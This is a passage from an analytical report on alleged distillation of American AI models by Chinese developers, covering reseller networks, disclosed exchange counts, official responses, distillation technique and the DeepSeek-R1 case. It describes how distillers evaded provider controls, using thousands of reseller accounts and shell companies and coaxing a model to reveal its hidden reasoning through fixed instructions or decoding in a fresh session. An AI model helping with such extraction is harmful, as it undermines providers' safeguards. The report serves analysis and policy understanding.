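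Similar outputs are even weaker evidence. Two models may share phrases and mistakes because they learned from the same public text or from the same third model. A useful test would check whether the suspected copy resembles its supposed source more than unrelated models released around the same time do. Uneven scores are also ambiguous. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3's weak results in cybersecurity and maths could point to distillation. But a developer that trained its model to do well on popular benchmarks would get a similar pattern of scores without copying another model.

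Fast progress is the weakest evidence that a model was copied, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, treats OpenAI's allegations as a sign that China relies on copying. A Chinese blogger quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* concluded that "this level of quality can't be achieved through distillation". Neither inference holds without some idea of how fast the company would have progressed without copying. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so there was no sudden jump to explain.

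### Transfer stations

Most of the accused companies reached American models through transfer stations, which resell access to them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes these resellers as part of a large grey market with its own suppliers and wholesalers. Its customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want the best American models and can't buy them directly. Some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations, which Chinese developers buy for training. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* cites a report that Chinese users and firms kept their access through resellers like these after American laboratories tightened their controls.

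A provider that finds a transfer station has therefore found requests from many customers. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September, Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars. Investigators have to separate these customers' requests before they can count each customer's exchanges.

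High volume doesn't prove distillation either. In two weeks in April, a Chinese app studio sent Claude about 2.36 million messages through Chinese resellers to run fake profiles on dating apps. That is more than 15 times the number of exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February.

A company can also distill a model without sending any suspicious traffic itself. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had asked questions for their own reasons, so a provider looking for repetitive requests would find nothing unusual. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect conversations for training. That seems likely, though reselling access is also profitable in itself.

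### The published counts

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. After its February post, it wrote to senators and White House officials in June, accusing Alibaba of running a distillation campaign against Claude. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the campaign targeted software engineering and reasoning in long tasks. The September report covered seven companies but gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax.

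| Source | Company accused | Period | Volume | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Included above |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges | Included above |
| Anthropic's June letter (Uren) | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million exchanges | About 25,000 |
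| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million exchanges | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million exchanges | 5,380 in one network |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Not given |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
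| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 requests | Over 1,500 |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six companies together | Since late 2024 | "Millions" of exchanges | Not given |
| OpenAI, September (CyberScoop) | Moonshot, for part of the activity | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 prompts | 4,000 |

Adding these numbers together would count some exchanges twice, because the June letter and the September report both cover Alibaba from 1 May to 5 June. If Alibaba sent requests at a steady rate, about 23 million of the 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fall in that period.

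The totals also can't be used to rank the companies, because they cover periods of very different lengths. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but it covers three months and DeepSeek's covers two weeks. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million a day and peaked at nearly three million.

The exchanges Anthropic counted served different purposes. During one ten-day stretch, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Many of Moonshot's were requests from its own customers, and Anthropic established only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. Other exchanges involved grading answers or writing code. Exchanges also differ in length, and one long programming session may contain more useful training material than a thousand short answers. A count of the word fragments each company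 collected and kept would be far more informative, but nobody has published one.

Finally, each figure covers only what one provider detected. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek rose from 150,000 in February to 12.1 million for two weeks in July. DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, and the totals don't show which. They also exclude transcripts that laboratories bought from others.

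### What the accused have answered

The Chinese government has responded to the allegations several times, but the accused companies have rarely responded. After the White House memorandum in April, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (quoted in Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the state-owned Global Times). In July, when the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3, China insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

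Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, answered the agencies' advisory in September: "China’s AI development is the result of high-level technological self-reliance and strength." ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) also quotes the ministry urging the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears". These replies reject the accusation as a whole without disputing any particular account, date or count.

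Each press report was published without a response from the companies. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo in February. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop before publication in July. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory. Alibaba had not answered even the Global Times when the newspaper published an article defending Chinese companies.

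An accused company's silence does not show that it copied a model, because reporters often allow only a few hours for a response and a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing. The company could make a much stronger case by letting an outside auditor inspect its training data, but that would expose trade secrets.

The Global Times did quote a defender of the Chinese companies, Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute. Tian told Chen and Zhang that the companies had advanced by lawful means and that Anthropic wanted to divert attention from its own misuse of data. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had used for training. Tian's point about Anthropic's consistency is fair, but it doesn't bear on who sent requests to Claude. Three months after his comments, Anthropic accused SenseTime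 as well.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some independent researchers objected to the July accusation for a better reason, a lack of evidence. The same month, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported that OpenAI's president would not endorse the claim, though OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot two months later. The researchers' objection was reasonable at the time, but the September disclosures have since strengthened the case that Moonshot collected American models' answers. They added much less about how Moonshot used those answers in K3.

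### Testing the advisory

In their September advisory, the American agencies went further than the companies. They called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Their argument for the first statement is that "the sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication indicate" that distillation is the "critical core" of development. But a company will do a lot of something cheap even if the benefit is modest. As thezvi remarks, Moonshot would clearly distill even if it helped only a little. He thinks distillation from Claude partly explains K3 but is "clearly nothing close to the whole story".

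The agencies would have to compare distillation with everything else the companies do to show that it is the core of their work. They estimate that the six companies extracted "billions of tokens" (word fragments) from American models, while pretraining a single large model takes trillions. This comparison understates distillation's importance, because developers use the data in post-training, where a small number of good examples can matter a lot. Epoch AI's finding that MiniMax and Zhipu spend heavily on their own experiments also suggests that these two companies do not mainly copy, although some of those experiments may involve distilled data.

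Anthropic's September report supports a more modest conclusion than the advisory's, but supports it better. If its account is accurate, several Chinese companies regularly used Claude in post-training and engineering. Alibaba, for example, used it to help build reinforcement learning environments and to advance research on model architecture. Such companies would lose something important without American models, but nobody outside them can say how much.

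The advisory also contains conflicting dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes two models released after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The original R1 had already been out for more than half a year by then. The agencies may have meant the later, updated versions of R1 and V3, but the dates they give for the distillation would still be too early.

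The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic wrote the same month that only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The case in which it describes an attempt on Fable is Zhipu's, not Moonshot's. The agencies may have seen something that Anthropic missed or left out. In their section on Moonshot, they list teacher models and targeted skills but don't say how they identified them.

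The advisory offers even less evidence that the Chinese government knew of the copying. The agencies twice call this "likely" without giving a reason. American intelligence analysts conventionally use that word for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%, so the statement itself leaves considerable doubt. The agencies may have classified evidence, but outsiders can't give it much weight without seeing it.

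The agencies allege that Beijing was aware of the copying, but do not say that it directed the companies. The allegation is more surprising the earlier Beijing knew. By the end of April 2026, it certainly knew about the accusations, because its foreign ministry had replied to them. Knowing in late 2024 that DeepSeek was running a campaign would mean much more, and ordering or funding one would mean more still.

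One of Anthropic's findings is evidence against this, at least for part of the Chinese state. Moonshot forwarded to Claude surveillance material, including video from cameras outside military facilities, from a user whom Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force. Officials who knew that this material was going to an American company would have had strong reason to stop it. But they could have known about the distillation without knowing that the companies were also forwarding their customers' data.

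## Estimating what distillation adds to a model

The best measurements of how much distillation helps come from developers who publish their training methods. Their models are much smaller than Kimi or the largest Qwen models, so the results apply only roughly to those larger models, but they show which stages of training benefit from another model's text.

### From probabilities to text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the original form of distillation in 2015. They wanted a small model that took little computing power to run and was nearly as good as a large one. They trained the small model to reproduce the probabilities that the large model gave to all the possible answers, rather than training it only on the correct answers.

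For a language model, the possible answers at each step are the tokens (word fragments) that could come next. The model gives each token i a raw score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature, and T = 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher T moves some probability from the most likely token to the others. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At T = 2 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the student gets a clearer signal about how the less likely tokens compare.

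The student computes its own softened probabilities qᵢ, and training adjusts its weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and his colleagues usually added a second term that rewards the known correct answer.

An API normally returns only text, which contains one token per position and none of the teacher's probabilities. The student then minimises −log q for the token the teacher sampled. Averaged over very many samples at the same position, this loss equals L at T = 1, so training on sampled text moves the student towards the same target. But long passages almost never repeat, so the student gets only one sampled token at each position, where the original method would give it a probability for each of some 150,000 tokens.

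The original method might become practical even if a provider revealed only a small share of its model's probabilities. In one set-up, *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) stored just 15 of the teacher's probabilities for each position, about 0.01% of the vocabulary. Training then no longer required running the teacher, and each step took 38% less time.

Closed models also hide most of their reasoning. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a model's answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning that led to them. That would explain why the accused companies worked so hard to recover the reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns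 in place of its reasoning, then opened a new session and had Claude turn the reference back into text.

### Where another model's text enters training

Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a good model for studying this because its developers published the data and recipe for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe these main stages:

1. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and other natural sources.
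2. Midtraining used another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen skills such as maths and programming. They included some reasoning traces from other models.
3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 2.25 million examples. Most of the reasoning traces came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek-R1.
4. Preference tuning used 200,000 pairs of answers and trained the model to favour the better one in each pair. The better answers came from Qwen3 32B and the worse ones from a tiny Qwen3 model.
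5. Reinforcement learning (RL) used about 100,000 tasks, which the model attempted itself.

The main teachers of this American model were Chinese open-weight models.

RL reinforces a model's successful attempts, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. If a model makes eight attempts and each has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one will succeed less than 1% of the time. If each has a 5% chance, at least one will succeed about a third of the time. A modest amount of text from a teacher model can raise the success rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the model can then improve by trial and error.

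In reinforcement learning (RL), the teacher's attempts are a poor substitute for the student's own. RL works by correcting the student's mistakes, and the teacher, a stronger model, makes different ones.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. The model had to fix software bugs (a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified) and complete command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0).

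| Further training | Bug fixing | Command-line jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| RL alone | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| SFT on a teacher's traces | 23.7% | 6.7% |
| SFT, then RL | 35.7% | 13.5% |

Reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing without supervised fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning it added 12 points on bug fixing and doubled the score on command-line jobs. The student needed a teacher, but it could use Z.ai's open-weight GLM-4.7 instead of a closed American model.

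Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, argued in June that developers can do without a teacher. DeepSeek had already used RL alone to train a large base model to reason. If a model rarely succeeds, its developer can sample many attempts, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on those, though this takes more compute. This is compatible with RL alone having failed on Qwen3-8B, because a larger base model is more likely to succeed occasionally from the start.

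Millidge thinks the real difficulties in RL include building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on. This weakens his case that access to American models matters little, because Anthropic says Alibaba and Zhipu used Claude for this kind of work. Without access, they would lose that help as well as the training text. Lambert doubts that the help amounts to much, since using a stronger model as a grader is messy and the best models are too expensive to run at that scale.

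### How much fine-tuning on a teacher's answers adds

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models that it had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, without RL. Epoch AI lists scores for four versions based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH are maths tests, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
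| 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The distilled version with 32 billion weights kept most of R1's ability on these tests. The smallest version kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Looking only at MATH would therefore overstate how much ability distillation transfers to a very small model.

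In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B. Its average score over 12 tests rose from 24% to 55%, compared with 43% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. This is a large gain from imitation alone, although the starting model had not been trained to reason at length. Comparisons between distilled models are less reliable. *OpenThoughts* reports that its model beat DeepSeek's by 20.5 points on GPQA, but it gives DeepSeek's model a score of 33.2%, while the table above gives 49.1%.

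The gains shrink as the student improves. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B made Olmo 3 worse, and concluded that Olmo 3 had almost reached the limit of what it could learn by imitation. The same Qwen3 answers helped in preference tuning, where they were paired with much worse answers to the same questions. After SFT, the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 scored 57.6% on AIME 2025, a newer edition of the maths test. Preference tuning raised this to 62.7%, and RL to 64.6%. On a test of following precise instructions, preference tuning lowered the score slightly and RL raised it by 12 points.

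So most of the maths ability in these small models was already present after SFT. Lambert expects SFT to account for less of the final result in the best models, because developers have greatly expanded RL. The Olmo team found some support for this when it extended RL on its 32-billion-weight model from 750 steps to 2,300. The model was still improving when the team ran out of compute.

#### Do the gains spread to other skills?

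Anthropic argues that a distiller captures general reasoning ability, which helps with nearly every task. In its own experiments, it found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the training examples contained little about those subjects. It published no scores, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect.

In one OpenThoughts experiment, Guha and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 31,600 of R1's answers to maths questions. Some of the gain spread beyond maths, as the model's average on two science tests rose from 29% to 46%, but its average on three programming tests fell from 17% to 12%. A developer who wants a model to be good at everything has to collect examples from each field, which helps explain why the campaigns against Claude covered so many kinds of task.

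### Strong models are often poor teachers

If American models are the best in the world, they ought to be the best teachers. Several recent experiments found otherwise.

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into command-line tasks. They selected 8,100 tasks that all four teacher models had solved, and trained a copy of the same student model on each teacher's solutions. All scores are from Terminal-Bench 2.0.

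| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student, 8 billion weights | Student, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was by far the strongest model but produced the weakest students. It solved a task in 3.8 turns on average, while DeepSeek took 7.3 and more often inspected the relevant files before changing anything. When the researchers removed these inspections from what the student had to imitate, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Claude seems to be harder to learn from because it skips intermediate steps.

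Most of these researchers work at Huawei, a Chinese technology company, but Raoof's American and European team also found that the strongest teacher did not produce the best student. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of that team's five candidate teachers, but its student fixed 22% of the bugs, while the student of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fixed 33%. Guha and colleagues likewise got better results using QwQ-32B as the teacher than using the stronger R1.

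Newer models are not reliably better teachers either. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini as possible teachers for a model learning to use websites. On a map site, the older version completed 78% of the tasks and the newer one completed 45%.

The choice of teacher still matters a great deal. In the OpenThoughts experiments, students taught to program by Microsoft's small Phi-4 reasoning model averaged about 15 points less than those taught by QwQ-32B. A teacher's value depends on how well it suits the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that the very large R1 often failed to teach a student with three billion weights, while a teacher with four billion could be too weak for a student with 14 billion.

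These findings count against the idea that Chinese companies need Claude in particular, but three differences limit how far they apply to Moonshot or Alibaba:

- Yang and colleagues used only tasks that every teacher could solve. The main attraction of a frontier model is that it can solve tasks that other models can't.
- OpenAI's API hides the reasoning of its models, while GLM and Kimi show theirs. This may be part of why GPT-5.3-Codex taught so badly. A company that has recovered the hidden reasoning would get more out of the same teacher.
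- The students had at most 32 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and a student that large can probably learn from solutions that confuse a small one.

The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of teacher. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, and the students trained on them scored anywhere from zero to 32% on bug fixing. Lambert considers good prompts the hardest part of the data to obtain. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude, which gave it realistic prompts along with the answers.

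### Counting the tokens

In Interconnects, Lambert estimated how much text the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February could have produced. Moonshot and MiniMax together accounted for about 16.4 million exchanges. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each:

- 16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens
- 16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained about 20 billion tokens, so the two companies could have collected eight to 20 times as much. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the same disclosure too few to matter.

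The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. A short question and answer might come to 1,000 tokens, which would bring the total down to 16 billion. In long programming sessions, the software usually resends the whole history with every request, so including requests in the total would count the same text many times. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI refers loosely to "billions of tokens", which doesn't rule out Lambert's range but suggests a smaller total.

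Under Lambert's assumption, the 151 million Alibaba exchanges in Anthropic's September figures would total between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, at least a quarter of the tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3. Either the average exchange was much shorter than 10,000 tokens, or Alibaba gathered far more text than it could use for fine-tuning.

The number of tokens was probably not the main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that about four billion tokens are enough to distill R1, which is less than 3% of Lambert's lower figure. The quality of the tasks and the share of answers with full reasoning would be better evidence of how much the campaigns helped than the token total.

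### Distillation and the compute gap

Epoch AI's analysis from April puts a rough size on the benefit. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The leading American companies have about ten times as much compute as the Chinese companies that compete with them.
2. A company with less compute can narrow the gap only through savings that help it more than they help its richer rivals. If both sides benefit equally from a new method, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.
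3. Inventing better methods probably doesn't favour the poorer company. Testing ideas at scale takes compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.
4. Reproducing other companies' methods helps both sides, and it takes time. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train its own model.
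5. Training on a richer company's outputs does favour the poorer company, and might reduce the compute it needs several-fold.
6. That is less than tenfold, so distillation narrows the gap without closing it.

If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, a tenfold compute disadvantage would in effect be a little over threefold. With a cut to a fifth, it would be twofold.

Epoch AI describes its evidence for the fifth step as patchy. Judging by the distilled versions of R1, distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the test, Epoch AI also looked for models that do well across many tests. It regards OpenAI's smaller "mini" models as distilled. They may have several times fewer weights than the originals, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini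 models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

The other example is Olmo 3, which came close to Qwen3 32B after training on about six times fewer tokens. Epoch AI treats the sixfold figure as an upper bound on distillation's effect, because the two models differ in many other ways. The figure also leaves out the compute used to generate the teacher's text. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU hours to generate synthetic data on Frontier, an American government supercomputer. Training the 32-billion-weight model took about 1.4 million GPU hours on newer chips. The chips differ too much for an exact comparison, but generating the data clearly took a large part of the compute.

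A company that buys synthetic data through an API uses the provider's chips to generate it. Lambert thinks this strongly appeals to Chinese companies, which have more money than they can spend on chips. Kyle Chan also testified to the House committee on China that distillation is a way for Chinese laboratories to cope with limited compute. On this view, access to Claude is partly a way around the limits on chip supply.

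### Can a student pass its teacher?

Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories this year, wrote in Interconnected that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. He has a point about pure imitation, because under Hinton's formula the student scores best when it matches the teacher exactly.

Developers rarely stop at pure imitation, though. If a teacher solves a problem in two attempts out of five, the developer can check the answers and train the student only on the correct ones, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher usually gives. Developers can also combine the strengths of several teachers, and continue with RL once the student has learned what it can from them.

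Students have outperformed their teachers on some tests. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities* cites a 1.7-billion-weight student that outperformed its 235-billion-weight teacher. Olmo 3.1 Think, the 32-billion-weight version with extended RL, scored 78.1% on AIME 2025 and 68.1% on a test of following precise instructions. Qwen3 32B, one of its teachers, scored 70.9% and 37.3% on those tests but did better on science questions and logic puzzles.

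So Chinese developers who use distillation can still take the lead, but distillation won't put them there. The methods that make a student model better than its teacher, particularly RL, need a lot of compute, and American companies have more of it. By the time a student passes last spring's Claude, Anthropic will normally have released a better one. Xu accepts that Chinese developers may eventually overtake American ones, because he expects capable researchers to get ahead with or without a teacher model.

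### If access ended tomorrow

The agencies' account implies that Chinese developers would be severely set back if American companies blocked all of them from distilling American models. The agencies claim that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, but they give no figures. Just Security says China's apparent efficiency clearly did not come from engineering alone. It relies on the February disclosures, which show what the Chinese developers collected but not what they gained from it.

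Lambert and Millidge expect a much smaller effect. Both build models using other models' outputs, so they have a professional interest in distillation, but they also know from experience what it contributes. Millidge thinks cutting off distillation would not severely hamper Chinese laboratories, because the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks distillation's contribution is shrinking.

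Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving compares a company that has a strong teacher with one that has none, so it doesn't contradict the experiments with small students. After a cut-off, Chinese companies could still learn from models such as GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, and from all the transcripts they have already saved. They would lose only the difference between Claude and the best substitute. On tasks that both can solve, the experiments suggest that this difference is close to zero, and may even favour the substitute.

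Another advantage of open-weight teachers is that developers can see their probabilities. Lambert notes that developers increasingly use multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt and several teachers rate each token by giving their own probabilities. This combines Hinton's method with the practice of RL, and it requires teachers that the developer owns or can download. But the developer has to run these teachers on its own chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

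Chinese companies could also pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. American companies spend billions of dollars a year on this, and Millidge sees no reason why Chinese experts couldn't do the same work. Xu found that China has no comparable industry yet, and one team told him that local suppliers' work was too poor to use. He thinks demand would solve this problem, and expects a cut-off to be "a temporary setback" for some laboratories.

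Xu thought the setback would be worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax, because technology giants can train on data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later accusations against Alibaba and Xiaomi suggest that even these giants value Claude's answers enough to go to great trouble for them, though they could probably manage without them. We can't tell from Anthropic's bans what would happen if a company lost access entirely. When Anthropic closed one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group.

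Chinese developers would lose most where American models are far ahead. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics. A Chinese developer starting in such a field could use answers from a frontier model to train its own model to the point where RL works. Without them, it would have to hire physicists or use far more compute on failed attempts. It would also lose Claude's help with programming and building practice tasks, though nobody has measured how much that help contributes.

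A cut-off would therefore probably delay Chinese companies only slightly in fields where their own models are already good, and by some months in new ones. This judgement rests on small experiments and informed opinion, since no company has published a comparison of large models trained with and without a closed teacher. The delay would grow if American companies kept advancing, because the substitutes and the saved transcripts would fall further behind the frontier.

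## Two disputed cases, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

American officials say that DeepSeek trained R1, and Moonshot trained Kimi K3, on answers from American models. Both companies have published enough about their methods for outsiders to check much of this. Release dates also help, because a developer can't train on answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. For each model, this section covers the allegation, whether the dates allow it, what the developer's technical papers show, what the developer couldn't have obtained from another model, and how much of the accusation the evidence supports.

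### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released V3, a conventional chat model, on 26 December 2024. It followed on 20 January 2025 with R1, which is built on the same base model but reasons at length before answering. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), technical commentators credited R1's low cost to its architecture, heavy use of reinforcement learning (RL), and ingenuity under American export controls.

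Before the end of the month, OpenAI suggested another explanation, telling the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. That timing would fit both models. But neither OpenAI nor Microsoft said publicly how much data these people took or what DeepSeek did with it.

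#### Reasoning without example traces

The best evidence that DeepSeek didn't simply copy R1's reasoning is R1-Zero, an experimental model it released on the same day. DeepSeek took the V3 base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and went straight to RL on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for keeping to the required format, and gave the two equal weight. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

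Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and sd is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The calculation uses no text from a teacher model. Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct, each correct answer has an Aᵢ of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME maths test rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to DeepSeek's January 2025 paper, or to 77.9%, according to the version Nature published that September. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. In the January paper, R1-Zero scored 73.3% on the GPQA science questions, slightly more than R1.

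Copied text could still have influenced V3, the model R1 started from. The January paper didn't discuss this, but the version published in Nature after peer review did. DeepSeek wrote that V3's pretraining data came from web pages and e-books and that it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. It also told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

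Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the V3 base model sometimes questioned and corrected its own work before any RL, so RL didn't create R1-Zero's reasoning from nothing. But RL did raise the model's score from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek also applied the method to a maths model that Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, and that model improved a great deal too.

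R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with several thousand readable worked examples. After a round of RL, it fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 reasoning examples, most of them correct answers generated by its own model, and 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and similar tasks. It then did more RL. A teacher model's answers could most easily have entered through the first few thousand examples or the 200,000 general ones. DeepSeek's denial about reasoning examples doesn't clearly cover the general ones.

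#### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous $5.576 million cost figure is for V3, not R1. In the V3 technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. In the Nature version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek put the extra cost of R1 and R1-Zero at $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at the same price.

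The reported hours are believable. Training a model takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported hours, each chip had to average around 340 trillion operations per second, about a third of an H800's maximum at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI puts R1's total at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1.

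The $5.6 million figure covers only V3's final training run. It excludes salaries and, according to the V3 report, earlier research and experiments. Many commentators ignored this and treated the figure as the cost of catching up with OpenAI. Epoch AI considers many of the claims about R1's low cost overstated.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading for a different reason, which is that it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission is probably small. GPT-4o's answers cost $10 per million tokens at the end of 2024, so even ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000 at list price, less than 2% of the total. The agencies may instead mean what American companies spent developing the models that produced the data, which would be far more but would not add to what DeepSeek itself spent.

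#### Which teachers existed in time

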